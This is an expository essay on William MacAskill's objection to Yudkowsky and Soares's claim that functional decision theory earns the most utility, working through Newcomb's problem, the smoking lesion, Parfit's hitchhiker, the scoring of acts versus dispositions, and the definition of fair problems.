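# MacAskill's objection to ranking decision theories by which one does best

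## The claim that functional decision theory gets the most utility, and MacAskill's objection

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when she cannot be sure what her options will lead to. Most theories share one rule. The agent gives each possible outcome a utility, a number for how much she values it. For each option, she multiplies each outcome's utility by the probability of that outcome if she takes the option, and adds up the products to get the option's expected utility. Then she takes the option with the highest expected utility. The theories differ on what "if she takes the option" means, and the difference shows mainly in odd cases where someone has predicted her choice.

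In *Functional Decision Theory*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares (2017) proposed the theory of that name. They defended it mainly by arguing that agents who follow it get more utility than agents who follow older theories. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2019) replied that "gets the most utility" can mean several things, and that the claim is not plausible on any of those meanings.

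### Three theories

Causal decision theory (CDT) holds that one should choose the act whose causal effects have the highest expected utility. Evidential decision theory (EDT) holds that one should choose the act that would be the best news to learn one had chosen. The two usually agree, since an act is normally good news because of what it causes. They disagree when an act is a sign of something good that it does not cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* contrasts efficacious acts with merely auspicious ones.

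Functional decision theory (FDT) holds that an agent should choose as if setting the output of its decision function wherever anything computes that function, including inside a predictor. A decision function is the mathematical rule that takes an agent's beliefs and goals and returns an act. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both adding 6288 and 1048. Neither affects the other, but if both work properly, they must show the same sum. An accurate predictor is related to the agent in roughly the same way, so an FDT agent who imagines choosing differently also imagines a different prediction. Yudkowsky and Soares call this link subjunctive dependence. They admit that working out in general what subjunctively depends on what is an open problem, perhaps the theory's largest.

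All three theories fit one formula, which Yudkowsky and Soares adapt from Allan Gibbard and William Harper. Leaving out the agent's observations, it reads:

EU(a) = Σ P(a ↪ o) · U(o)

The sum runs over the possible outcomes o, and the hooked arrow stands for "if the agent did a, o would result". In EDT, the arrow is read as ordinary conditional probability. In CDT, the agent changes the act in its model of the world and traces only what the act causes. In FDT, the agent changes the output of the decision function and traces everything that depends on that output. The three theories can therefore give three different values for "the expected utility of a", and this causes much of the later difficulty in deciding which theory gets the most utility.

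### Three problems

Robert Nozick introduced Newcomb's problem in 1969. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, an agent faces a transparent box A containing $1,000 and an opaque box B containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take both boxes ("two-boxing") or only box B ("one-boxing"). A predictor that has been right 99% of the time put the million in B if and only if it predicted that she would take only B. The predictor has left, and the contents of B are already fixed.

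An EDT agent treats her choice as evidence about what is in B. If she one-boxes, B is 99% likely to be full, so one-boxing is worth $990,000 in expectation, against $11,000 for two-boxing, and she one-boxes. A CDT agent reasons that nothing she does now can change what is in B. If p is the probability that B is full, one-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more whatever p is, so she takes both boxes. An FDT agent one-boxes. She calculates the same two totals as the EDT agent, but she evaluates each option by supposing that her decision function returns it both in her own head and in the predictor's model of her.

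In the smoking lesion problem, due to Brian Skyrms, EDT looks like the loser. In this imaginary world smoking does not cause cancer. An arterial lesion makes people love smoking and also gives them a fatal lung cancer 99% of the time, while people without the lesion get the cancer 1% of the time. Smoking is worth the equivalent of $1,000 to the agent and avoiding death from cancer is worth $1,000,000. The EDT agent refrains, because taking up a cigarette would be evidence that she has the lesion. With these stakes, it is enough that smoking raises her estimate of her cancer risk by more than a tenth of a percentage point. The CDT agent smokes, since abstaining protects nobody. So does the FDT agent: the lesion contains no model of her reasoning, and she holds her risk of cancer fixed when she imagines choosing otherwise. (Some versions of EDT do smoke here, as Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge,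 but those versions also two-box in Newcomb's problem.)

In Parfit's hitchhiker, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, FDT gives a different answer from both CDT and EDT. An agent is dying in the desert, and a driver offers her a lift to the city if she will pay $1,000 from a cash machine on arrival. The driver cannot enforce the deal but can detect lies with 99% accuracy, and being left behind would cost the agent the equivalent of $1,000,000. Once she is in the city, paying would only cause her a loss, and learning that she pays would be bad news, so CDT and EDT both recommend keeping the money. An agent who can foresee that she will keep it cannot honestly promise to pay, so the driver leaves her in the desert. The FDT agent pays, because the driver's judgment in the desert depended on what her decision function returns in the city. If the driver misjudges 1% of payers and 1% of refusers,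 a payer's expected loss is $10,990 and a refuser's is $990,000.

| Problem | CDT | EDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | takes both boxes | takes only box B | takes only box B |
| Smoking lesion | smokes | refrains | smokes |
| Parfit's hitchhiker, on reaching the city | keeps the $1,000 | keeps the $1,000 | pays |

### "Why ain'cha rich?"

People argued for decision theories by pointing to how much their followers win long before FDT. In 1981 David Lewis, a committed two-boxer, recorded the one-boxers' taunt: if you're so smart, why ain'cha rich? One-boxers end up with millions while two-boxers get only thousands, so to one-boxers it seems perverse to call two-boxing rational.

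Gibbard and Harper gave the standard answer, which Lewis endorsed in *Why Ain'cha Rich?*. The two-boxer could not have got the million, because Box B was already empty when she chose, and refusing the $1,000 would have left her with nothing. She is poor because "the riches were reserved for the irrational". James Joyce, another causal decision theorist, put the answer into a dialogue that Yudkowsky quotes in an earlier essay, *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*. In it, Irene is rich and Rachel, who took the extra money Irene refused, is not. Rachel can admit that she would like to be Irene's type, since people of that type find a million waiting, but she is then "wishing for Irene's options, not sanctioning her choice".

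Wells's *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* makes the point with a variant that has no predictor. An observer fills the opaque box for people judged to have blue eyes and leaves it empty for everyone else. Blue-eyed Blue always takes one box, and green-eyed Green always takes two. Blue gets far richer, even though Blue gives up $1,000 every time and Green could never have done better. Wells argues that average wealth is evidence of how well people decide only when they had equal opportunities, and that in Newcomb's problem they did not.

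Yudkowsky replies that a being who pays people for having a gene, or for reasoning in one particular way, does reward something other than their choices, but that Newcomb's predictor pays anyone who will predictably leave box A, whatever their reasoning. Rachel was therefore free to make the choice she envies Irene for. Both sides agree that Irene has the money, but they disagree about whether the full box is part of her circumstances or something she gets by choosing as she does.

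Lewis did not think his answer should move the other side. He tried to build a mirror image of Newcomb's problem, in which the predictor rewards whatever is irrational by the evidentialist's standard, and found that the story was contradictory. Once the predictor has convincingly announced which choice will earn the million, making that choice becomes the best news, and therefore rational by EDT's standard. So a causal decision theorist can expect to see the irrational get rich, while an evidential decision theorist can see it only by surprise, and may consistently refuse to believe that it happens. Lewis concluded that "it's a standoff." Wells makes the related point that an option's expected return is its expected utility as EDT calculates it, so anyone who says that rational agents maximize expected return has already sided with EDT.

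Philosophers remain divided over Newcomb's problem. In PhilPapers' *Survey Results* for 2020, 39% of 1,071 respondents accepted or leaned toward taking two boxes, and 31% toward taking one. Among 48 decision theorists, 73% favored two boxes and 21% favored one, according to *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, a post that breaks the answers down by field.

### The argument from utility

Yudkowsky and Soares thought that FDT changed this debate. When CDT and EDT were the only candidates, a two-boxer could point out that EDT, the one-boxer's theory, fails in the smoking lesion problem, and could attribute its success in Newcomb's problem to a lucky choice of problem. FDT gets the million in Newcomb's problem and also smokes in the smoking lesion. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that dismissing FDT on the ground that Newcomb's problem rewards irrationality would assume that one-boxing is irrational,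 which is the point in dispute.

They also deny that one-boxing and refraining from smoking must be either both right or both wrong. A CDT agent would readily accept a binding commitment to one-box if it were offered before the predictor made the prediction. But she would refuse a binding commitment not to smoke, because it would do nothing for her chances of survival. So even by CDT's own standards, the two problems differ in some way that matters to choice.

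They use the name "the argument from utility" when discussing a variant in which both boxes are transparent. The predictor fills box B only for agents who would leave the $1,000 behind even after seeing that B is full. CDT and EDT agents would take both boxes, so they almost always find B empty, while FDT agents would leave the $1,000 and almost always find a million dollars in B. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, likewise concludes that this case lets one raise the "why ain'cha rich?" objection against both CDT and EDT. He also traces the wish to tie rationality to success back to David Gauthier, Edward McClennen and Christopher Meacham. Meacham cautiously holds that expecting a theory's followers to be generally richer is a prima facie reason to favor it.

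Yudkowsky and Soares put far more weight on the idea. They give two further arguments for one-boxing in the transparent case. One is that CDT and EDT agents would commit to it beforehand if they could. The other is that an EDT agent would pay for a blindfold to avoid seeing what is in box B, and a rational agent should not have to pay to avoid information. But they say that both arguments get their force from the argument from utility. "Utility has primacy," they write, and they think FDT is the better theory because it succeeds in getting utility. They add that anyone would be glad to hear that a beloved daughter follows FDT, and that it would be strange if parents had reason to hide the correct theory of rationality from their children.

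Their claim that FDT gets the most utility covers only what they informally call fair problems, roughly those where the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves. They accept that no theory beats all others in every setting, since someone could always set out to punish FDT agents. Some restriction of this sort is hard to avoid. In *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, Weatherson (2024) describes a coin-guessing game against an accurate predictor in which an EDT agent averages 42 units of utility and a follower of one version of CDT averages 127. He holds that, for almost any two theories, either can come out ahead depending on the problem chosen.

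### MacAskill's post

MacAskill published his critique on September 13, 2019 on LessWrong, a discussion site of the rationalist community, where many people took FDT very seriously. Most academic decision theorists did not, and they had said little in public about why. One exception was Schwarz, who had refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal and then published his complaints in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). He observed that whether FDT agents fare better depends on the environment, how one measures faring better, and what the agents care about.

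MacAskill wrote the post after Carl Shulman, a researcher, suggested they try a quick way to find the source of the disagreement. He warns that it is sloppier than a philosophy paper and short on references, says he is "not much of a decision theorist", and doubts he will have time for the comments. He also asks readers to take the criticism as a sign of respect. He was responding to the 2017 paper, though he had also read a draft of *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020).

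In Sections III to VI of the post, MacAskill argues that FDT sometimes gives bizarre advice (in a case called Bomb, it recommends knowingly burning to death to save $100), that it fails to one-box in most versions of Newcomb's problem, that tiny physical changes can reverse its recommendations, and that no fact determines which physical processes run the same algorithm. Section VII addresses the claim that FDT agents get the most utility. A defender who could establish that claim might accept some strange advice because the theory works. Without it, there would be little reason to adopt FDT even if all the other objections were fully answered.

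MacAskill agrees with "something like the spirit" of judging theories by utility achieved. His complaint is that Yudkowsky and Soares's use of the criterion is "unhelpfully ambiguous". One can describe his argument as a denial that there is any theory-neutral score on which FDT wins, and as a charge that the class of fair problems is gerrymandered, but "theory-neutral" and "gerrymandered" are descriptions of the argument. What he says about fair problems is that Yudkowsky and Soares cannot define the class or explain why it is interesting. In brief, the charges are these:

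- Yudkowsky and Soares state the criterion in at least six ways. They speak of what FDT agents get, of averages over repeated dilemmas, of utility "in expectation", of what theories achieve in practice, of results in fair problems, and of results in possible worlds other than the agent's own.
- The commonest version asks which decision procedure would earn an agent the most over her lifetime. MacAskill takes CDT and EDT to be standards for judging acts, so the contest compares theories with different evaluative focal points, that is, theories that evaluate different kinds of thing.
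- Which procedure earns the most depends on what the world is like. In a world that burns FDT agents at the stake, almost anything else is better.
- The best procedure for a real person is none of the three theories. It is a bundle of rough heuristics, because no brain could carry out the full calculations at every moment.
- To say that FDT appears superior in the classic problems begs the question, since a causal decision theorist thinks two-boxing has the higher expected utility and an evidential decision theorist thinks the same of not smoking.
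- Abram Demski, commenting on a draft, proposed scoring by expected utility according to the prior, the probabilities held before any observation within the problem. MacAskill finds this nowhere in the 2017 paper and doubts both that it is a good test and that FDT passes it.

The charge of begging the question repeats Lewis's standoff, now with three parties. If "utility" means expected utility, each theory does best on its own reading of the hooked arrow. Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that they are counting the money agents actually receive, which is the same on every reading. They would then have to say whether the money is a score for the act or for the kind of agent who performs it, which problems they are adding it up over, and whether they start counting before or after the agent has seen what is in the boxes.

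## Choosing what to score: acts, dispositions or decision procedures

If Yudkowsky and Soares do count money, they could credit Irene's million to her act of leaving the $1,000 behind, to her being the sort of person who leaves it, or to the method of reasoning that led her to leave it. The choice matters because the act cost Irene $1,000, while being the sort of person who would do it got her the million.

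### Evaluative focal points

*A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* borrows the term "evaluative focal point" from moral philosophy for the kind of thing a theory evaluates. Acts are the usual focal point, but a theory can also evaluate motives, characters, dispositions, beliefs or sets of rules. It can evaluate any of these directly, by their own consequences, or indirectly, through the evaluation of something else. MacAskill's example is Brad Hooker's rule-consequentialism, which judges sets of rules by their consequences and acts by whether they conform to the best set. On that view, an act can be right even if another act would have had better consequences.

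MacAskill also separates a criterion of rightness, the standard that makes an act right, from a decision procedure, the method an agent actually uses. Checkmate is the standard for winning at chess, but a player who thinks only about checkmate will play badly. She will do better with rules of thumb, such as keeping the queen back early on and valuing rooks above bishops, though this doesn't make checkmate the wrong standard. Similarly, a utilitarian may do more good by keeping promises and almost never lying than by trying to calculate everyone's wellbeing before each act. Someone who has never heard of utilitarianism could even act rightly by its standard all her life.

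MacAskill could not tell which of these things FDT is supposed to assess, and the wording of the 2017 paper supports his complaint. Its formula evaluates the outputs of a decision function, but its case for the theory mostly evaluates agents, decision theories or predispositions. Yudkowsky and Soares write that "FDT agents attain high utility in a host of decision problems". When they compare Newcomb's problem with the smoking lesion, they ask which sort of agent does best, measured by "how much utility we expect them to attain, on average" over many repetitions. Elsewhere they judge decision theories by "how much utility they tend to achieve in practice". Near the end they credit the FDT agent with "the optimal predisposition for whatever fair dilemma she encounters". In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz takes them to be scoring patterns of behavior by how good those patterns are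 for the agent, which is close to MacAskill's reading that they want the best procedure to run over a lifetime. Yudkowsky and Soares concede in their conclusion that they do not yet know, on a formal level, "what optimality consists in".

### Scoring Newcomb's problem

Imagine 1,000 one-boxers and 1,000 two-boxers, and a predictor who is right about 99% of each group.

| | Box B full | Box B empty | Average |
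|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxers | 990 people get $1,000,000 | 10 people get $0 | $990,000 |
| Two-boxers | 10 people get $1,001,000 | 990 people get $1,000 | $11,000 |

Each of the two middle columns compares people who faced the same box. In both, the two-boxers are $1,000 ahead. The last column compares the groups as wholes, and there the one-boxers are $979,000 ahead, because nearly all of them found a full box. Nobody in this debate disputes the figures. (Yudkowsky and Soares print $999,000 as the EDT agent's expected utility from one-boxing, but that is a misprint. They give the correct $990,000 for the FDT agent.)

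The smoking lesion shows that choosing what to score takes more than deciding between the middle columns, which appear to favor CDT, and the last column, which appears to favor FDT. To work out what an EDT agent does there, Yudkowsky and Soares reuse the agent's model of Newcomb's problem and change only the labels, so that refraining replaces one-boxing and surviving replaces the full box. In a population that fits the model, people who refrain average $990,000 and smokers average $11,000. If we group people by what they do and compare averages, refraining wins by exactly as much as one-boxing does, so this way of scoring favors EDT in both problems. A defender of FDT, who wants both one-boxing and smoking to come out on top, has to score something else.

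### Greene's experiments

Greene likens a decision theorist to a pharmacist testing a drug. The pharmacist varies one thing, the independent variable, controls for whatever it does not affect, and observes the outcome. A decision theorist does the same in thought experiments, where the results follow from the description of the problem. Greene argues that the theorist must first decide whether to vary acts or decision theories.

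If she varies the act, she has to control for the prediction, since the act does not cause it, and two-boxing comes out $1,000 ahead. If she varies people's decision theory, the prediction becomes one of the effects, because the predictor responds to what kind of chooser each person is. People whose theory recommends one-boxing then tend to get the million. In the lesion case, people's decision theory does not affect whether they have the lesion, so every group contains the same share of people who have it, and the groups differ only in how much enjoyment they get from smoking.

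| What is scored | Newcomb's problem | Smoking lesion |
|---|---|---|
| Acts, controlling for everything they do not cause | two-boxing wins by $1,000 | smoking wins by $1,000 |
| Groups of people who act alike | one-boxing wins by $979,000 | refraining wins by $979,000 |
| Decision theories, adopted before any prediction | one-boxing wins by $979,000 | smoking wins by $1,000 |

The rows match the recommendations of CDT, EDT and FDT, in that order. Greene concludes that one-boxers and two-boxers need not disagree about expected utility, and he calls framing their dispute that way "a needless distraction". Someone who cares only about causes can favor one-boxing, provided she is asking what decision theories cause.

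Greene scores theories by how well people do because, once we remove differences in ability, belief and luck, we would expect the people who do best to be the most rational. Lack of ability and false beliefs can keep a person from her goals, but "it is odd to regard her rationality as a further hindrance". This argument has some force, but a causal decision theorist can resist it. Greene himself says that anyone who scores acts should accept that rational agents sometimes end up worse off, and should stop complaining that the predictor rewards irrationality.

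Greene's way of scoring supports FDT in fewer cases than Yudkowsky and Soares need. His experiment starts when a person can first adopt a decision theory. If the predictor made the prediction before she was born, no theory she adopts can affect it, and Greene says that an experiment on such a case would test an "agent generator" rather than her rationality. FDT still recommends one-boxing in that case, as long as the predictor worked from an accurate model of her reasoning.

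### Whether FDT competes with CDT

MacAskill says that if Yudkowsky and Soares are looking for the best decision procedure, then FDT is "not playing the same game" as CDT and EDT, which philosophers propose as criteria of rightness for acts.

MacAskill is right that a procedure's high score does not settle which act is right. Settling that takes a further principle, and Gauthier once defended one. In Greene's restatement, if following a plan maximized expected utility at some earlier time, the agent should carry out its later steps when the time comes. Gauthier later adopted a weaker principle, that the agent should follow through only if doing so leaves her better off than if she had never committed herself. Under this weaker principle, the hitchhiker should still pay, because paying $1,000 after a rescue is better than dying in the desert. But someone whose threat has failed to deter no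 longer has a reason to carry it out.

Even so, the theories conflict over what the hitchhiker should do at the cash machine. According to CDT she should keep the $1,000, and according to FDT she should hand it over. There are at least two ways to use FDT to judge her act. In the comments on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, Abram Demski, who counts himself among FDT's defenders, suggests that FDT directly evaluates the output of an algorithm given particular inputs, which is very close to an act. Another commenter proposes an indirect version, in which an act is right if it would be performed by the agent that CDT recommends building for a known problem. Both versions yield a criterion of rightness that conflicts with CDT's. MacAskill's objection therefore damages the argument from utility more than FDT itself, because it shows that the argument lacks a step from "this procedure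 earns the most" to "this act is right".

### Daughters and heuristics

MacAskill replies to the argument about the beloved daughter that the best theory for her depends on the world she lives in. If she might have a gene that causes cancer, he would hope that she adopts EDT. But if he knew whether she had the gene and she didn't know, he would hope for CDT. If long-dead predictors had filled opaque boxes for her, he would hope for EDT or FDT. But if he knew what was in the boxes and she didn't, he would again hope for CDT.

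One commenter objected to the gene example on the grounds that once the daughter is born, her decision theory makes no difference to her genes. This objection seems decisive if the parent is choosing what to teach her. It is less obviously decisive if the parent is choosing what to hope for, because people do hope for good news about things nobody can change. In either case, her decision theory would be poor evidence about her genes. In the smoking lesion problem, abstaining is good news because it suggests that a person does not crave cigarettes. If the daughter abstains because she follows EDT, her abstaining does not suggest that she lacks the craving. Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar point about whole populations. If everyone followed EDT, nobody would smoke, and smoking would no longer be correlated with the lesion.

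Newcomb's problem is a better example. A parent who teaches her daughter to one-box before the predictor studies her will probably get her the million, but teaching her the same thing a day after the prediction costs the daughter $1,000. The best theory to teach therefore depends on the date, even though the parent has no false belief in either case and nobody punishes FDT agents as such.

Yudkowsky and Soares agree with MacAskill that no real person could do the full calculations. They study ideal agents because they expect limited agents to have similar relative strengths and weaknesses, but they do not test this. Greene would treat it as a separate experiment that fixes a set of problems, the agent's mental abilities and a time limit, then compares how well each theory does on average. A few good habits might do better than FDT in that experiment, even if FDT beats CDT among agents with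 unlimited computing power. The point about heuristics therefore counts against FDT as advice for people, but not as an ideal.

### Begging the question

MacAskill's charge of begging the question rests on the fact that each camp calculates expected utility in its own way, and so has its own verdict on the classic problems. (MacAskill writes that EDT adherents favor smoking. This is a slip, since standard EDT says not to smoke. His argument only needs them to disagree with FDT, so it survives the correction.)

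Yudkowsky and Soares had used the same kind of argument against CDT. Causal decision theorists often appeal to dominance: two-boxing is better by $1,000 whatever is in box B. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that this holds only if one imagines the act changing while the prediction stays fixed, as a CDT agent does. If one imagines the prediction changing too, two-boxing looks worse. Under EDT's way of comparing options, refraining from smoking "dominates" smoking. They conclude that dominance is not a neutral criterion and turn instead to utility achieved in practice, which they think will do better.

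Expected utility is no more neutral a standard than dominance, for the reason Yudkowsky and Soares gave about dominance. Money is a neutral unit, but one still has to choose which people to compare and what to control for. Greene argues for his choice, but Yudkowsky and Soares mostly take theirs for granted, and to that extent MacAskill's objection applies to them.

### Global CDT

MacAskill thinks one can keep what is attractive in FDT without adopting it. He praises the rationalist community for asking what sort of agent to be, a question academic decision theorists tend to neglect. He proposes evaluating everything with one's favorite theory. In global CDT, the right act is the act with the best expected effects, the right disposition is the disposition with the best expected effects, and the same applies to anything else one evaluates.

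MacAskill illustrates this with the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two people does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would do better if both cooperated. Global CDT implies that defecting is the right act if the other person would use the money poorly. It also implies that a cooperator is the right sort of person to be if she will face such dilemmas repeatedly, if her past conduct affects who she gets to deal with, or if others can tell what she is like. MacAskill says that similar things hold for blackmail and for Parfit's hitchhiker. He rejects the label "rational irrationality" because the disposition is rational and the act that comes from it is irrational, so no single thing is both.

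Under global CDT, then, the hitchhiker should be someone who pays, even though paying is wrong. Some readers will find that an accurate description of an awkward situation, while others will want a theory that settles what she should do at the cash machine. Global CDT also has a practical gap, because it evaluates a disposition by what adopting it would cause, and a disposition adopted today cannot change yesterday's prediction. An agent who first hears of Newcomb's problem when the boxes are already in front of her therefore has no reason under global CDT to one-box, or to become a one-boxer for that occasion, whereas under FDT she should still one-box.

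### Whether a theory should endorse itself

Demski's main reply is that the three theories are not on a par, even though each is optimal by its own standard. In many of the paper's cases, CDT and EDT agents would choose FDT if they could pick a decision procedure for later problems, while an FDT agent would stay with FDT. He thinks that carefully distinguishing between levels only makes this argument clearer, since the best procedures should follow the best policies, and the best policies should take the best acts. He allows that FDT may not be the only theory with this kind of consistency, "to the extent that it even is that".

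Yudkowsky and Soares likewise expect a correct decision theory to endorse its own use. They say that FDT is, as far as they know, "reflectively stable in fair problems", whereas under CDT an agent should abandon CDT for future dilemmas but keep using it in ones already under way. So a CDT agent would pick a procedure that one-boxes when the prediction is made after the switch but, unlike FDT, two-boxes when the prediction was made before it.

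The test has some force because it uses CDT's own standard. A causal decision theorist has to admit that she would pay to become someone who acts irrationally by that standard. Simon Burgess and James Joyce, among others, accept this. They can add that choosing what kind of agent to be is a different act from choosing boxes, with different effects, so CDT's advice about one does not contradict its advice about the other. A criterion of rightness also does not fail merely because it is unhelpful to think about while deciding, as the chess example shows. The test counts against CDT only if a decision theory is supposed to be a procedure as well as a standard, and that is part of what the two sides disagree about.

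Self-endorsement is also weak evidence for a decision theory, though a theory's failure to endorse itself may count against it. Yudkowsky and Soares invent "alphabetical decision theory", an obviously bad rule that always picks the option that comes first in the alphabet. Offered a choice by name between alphabetical, causal, evidential and functional decision theory, its followers would choose alphabetical.

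### "Winning" and commitment

Clifton and DiGiovanni (2024), in *Winning isn't enough*, make a broader version of MacAskill's complaint. They describe a pervasive feeling among their fellow AI safety researchers that one should choose the norms of rationality that are "the ones that win". They argue that any way of spelling this out either lets a very wide range of beliefs and decisions count as rational, or sets an objective that has nothing to do with what we ultimately want unless we add substantive assumptions.

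In Newcomb's problem, principles about performance either fail to decide between CDT and FDT or need further justification. Defenders of both theories can claim to follow "Never choose an option that is certain to be worse", because the theories differ on what would happen if the agent chose otherwise. "Choose as the richest group of agents chooses" gives definite advice, but an agent who wants money for herself needs some reason to care about a group average. Clifton and DiGiovanni conclude that we also need principles that do not rest on performance. Their examples from the theory of belief are Occam's razor and the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to possibilities when nothing favors one over another. FDT could still be correct on this view, but its defenders would have to argue on other grounds for its account of what would happen if the agent chose otherwise.

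A proposal from July 2026, which takes up MacAskill's remark about different games, is to interpret FDT-style theories as theories of commitment. Nearly everyone agrees that binding oneself in advance can be beneficial, for instance to refuse blackmail. Under the proposal, an agent makes one general commitment now, to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. Decision theory would then study which choices are rational, and commitment theory would study how to bind one's future self to choices that may not be rational. The advice in particular cases matches FDT's. This goes further than McClennen's older theory of resolute choice, in which an agent keeps only the resolutions she has actually made. As Greene notes, such an agent two-boxes if Newcomb's problem comes without warning.

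A causal decision theorist could accept most of this, since she can still say that the hitchhiker acts irrationally in paying. Yudkowsky and Soares would find it harder to accept, because they want to reserve the word "rational" for procedures that our best theory of action endorses, and on the commitment reading FDT's advice no longer qualifies as rational.

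## Choosing which problems count as fair

Anyone who agrees to score whole decision theories, as Greene does, still has to choose the problems to score them on. They can't include every conceivable problem, because for any theory there are some in which people do worse for following it. Even alphabetical decision theory comes first if a reliable predictor rewards exactly the people who follow it. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this and claim only that their theory does best on fair problems, so their ranking depends on which problems count as fair.

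### The definition and an earlier version

Yudkowsky and Soares informally define a problem as fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on how she behaves in that problem. This rules out tricking her about her situation and rewarding her for her decision theory or for what she would do in some other problem. They hope that one theory can match or beat all its rivals on fair problems, "if a satisfactory notion of 'fairness' can be formalized". They say they have not managed to construct an intuitively fair problem in which FDT loses.

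They count Newcomb's problem as fair because its predictor responds only to choices. They argue that even if an agent has no say in which decision procedure she runs, it doesn't follow that she has no say in what she does.

Yudkowsky had already drawn a similar line in 2010, when he was developing timeless decision theory, a forerunner of FDT. He called a problem action-determined if the only thing about the agent that affects the outcome is what she has actually done. In a decision-determined problem, the outcome can also depend on what sort of choice she makes at a decision she really does face, so other people can respond to her choice before she makes it. Newcomb's problem is decision-determined but not action-determined. (Nozick's original version is neither, since his predictor leaves box B empty for anyone expected to decide by tossing a coin, and so cares about how people decide.)

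Yudkowsky held that CDT cannot be beaten on action-determined problems, and that an agent who picks the best sort of choice to make cannot be beaten on decision-determined ones. The second class includes the first, so his agent also does as well as CDT on action-determined problems.

He also had a reason to care about the larger class. The driver in Parfit's hitchhiker isn't trying to reward irrationality. Even a completely selfish driver would want to know whether the passenger will pay, and would leave her behind if she won't. People constantly predict one another in this way, so a theory that handles only action-determined problems will do badly in ordinary dealings with them.

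### Differing from a copy of Fiona

Yudkowsky and Soares call their FDT agent Fiona, their CDT agent Carl and their EDT agent Eve. Suppose a mind reader gives $1,000,000 to anyone she predicts will take only box B. Fiona gets the money, and so would Carl if he one-boxed out of habit. Now suppose the mind reader gives it only to people who follow EDT. Eve gets the million whatever she does, and nothing Fiona could do would earn it. By the definition, the first problem is clearly fair and the second clearly unfair, and most people would probably agree.

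A footnote in the paper describes a harder case, in which someone has a copy of Fiona and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. Suppose there are two buttons and the copy presses the left one. The rule is then the same for everybody: pressing left loses and pressing right wins. It doesn't mention anyone's decision theory or what anyone would do in another problem, and all the players can have accurate beliefs, so the game seems to meet the definition. Yet Carl and Eve can win, while Fiona always loses unless she can toss a coin that the copy doesn't share, because whatever leads her to press a button leads her copy to press the same one.

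The same trick works against any theory that always gives the same answer to the same problem. If games like this are fair, no theory can match its rivals on every fair problem, so the theory Yudkowsky and Soares hope for cannot exist.

Yudkowsky and Soares say that a game in which Fiona has to act differently from a copy of herself is intuitively unfair to her. They say we should compare her result with Carl's in a game where he has to act differently from a copy of himself, in which case both lose. But they admit that they don't know how to convert problems this way in general, or whether every problem has such a counterpart.

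The conversion also matters in one of their main examples, a prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against a perfect psychological twin. Each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect, while a lone defector gets $1,001,000 and the cooperator gets nothing. Carl and his twin both defect, so he gets $1,000. Fiona and her twin both cooperate, so she gets $1,000,000. But Carl and Fiona had different opponents. If each played a copy of Fiona that cooperates, Carl would get $1,001,000, which is $1,000 more than Fiona. Giving each agent her own twin may well be the right comparison, but it needs a defense that the informal definition doesn't provide.

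### MacAskill's charge

The footnote confirms MacAskill's complaint, in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, that the class of fair problems has no definition. His other complaint, that Yudkowsky and Soares can't say why the class is interesting, is weaker. A decision theory tells people what to do, so it makes sense to test it on problems where only what they do matters, and the hitchhiker case shows that such problems also arise outside thought experiments.

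MacAskill's world in which people burn FDT's followers at the stake is plainly unfair by the definition. Yudkowsky and Soares would say that FDT's results there are no evidence of how good it is for making decisions, just as CDT's results in a world that punishes CDT would be no evidence about CDT. That is a good answer if the question is how well a theory chooses. But MacAskill raises the case in reply to their argument about the beloved daughter, and a parent who wants her daughter to flourish cares about every problem the daughter is likely to meet, fair or not. Yudkowsky and Soares can limit the comparison to fair problems, but their argument about the daughter supports FDT only if unfair problems are rare or roughly balance out.

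### What "depends" means

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz asks what it means for the outcome to "depend" only on the agent's behavior. If it means that her behavior is evidence about the outcome, EDT will often do better than FDT, and evidential decision theorists will say this is the right standard. Causal decision theorists will say Newcomb's problem is unfair, because the outcome also depends on what is in box B, which the agent can't control. Schwarz can vaguely see a reading on which FDT agents get more in the long run in many fair problems, but he calls it "very special and peculiar" and tailored to FDT.

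The smoking lesion lends some support to the suspicion that the class of fair problems is gerrymandered. Yudkowsky and Soares count the problem as a win for FDT over EDT. But whether someone gets cancer in it depends on her arteries and hardly on her behavior, so the problem isn't fair on a strict reading of the term. They could treat the lesion as a chance event, like the predictor's occasional mistakes, but only if the agent's choice has no relevant connection with the lesion. EDT's defenders deny this condition, which holds according to FDT.

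### Procreation

Schwarz's own counterexample is called Procreation. Someone is deciding whether to have children and knows that having them would make her life miserable. She has reason to believe that her father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against procreating, there is a significant probability that she wouldn't exist, and she would much rather exist miserably than not at all. So FDT recommends that she procreate. A CDT agent in her place reasons that she already exists, so she chooses not to have children and is happy.

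Suppose, for illustration, that a happy life is worth 100, a miserable one 80 and not existing 0, and that a father whose theory tells him not to procreate has a child anyway half the time. An FDT agent then compares 80 for procreating with an average of 50 for not procreating, and procreates.

| The father follows | FDT agent gets | CDT agent gets |
|---|---|---|
| FDT, whoever the child is | 80 | 100 |
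| the same theory as the child | 80 | 50 on average |

Heighn, who defends FDT, calls the problem unfair because it specifies that the father follows FDT. An FDT agent can't do better than to procreate, and she suffers for following FDT rather than for anything she decides. Heighn prefers the version in the second row, where FDT wins. In *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory*, omnizoid (who also writes as Bentham's Bulldog) replies that FDT agents could have done better by following CDT. Heighn answers that following CDT wasn't an option, since the choice was whether to procreate. The exchange ends with omnizoid insisting that people who take CDT's advice are happy and people who take FDT's are miserable.

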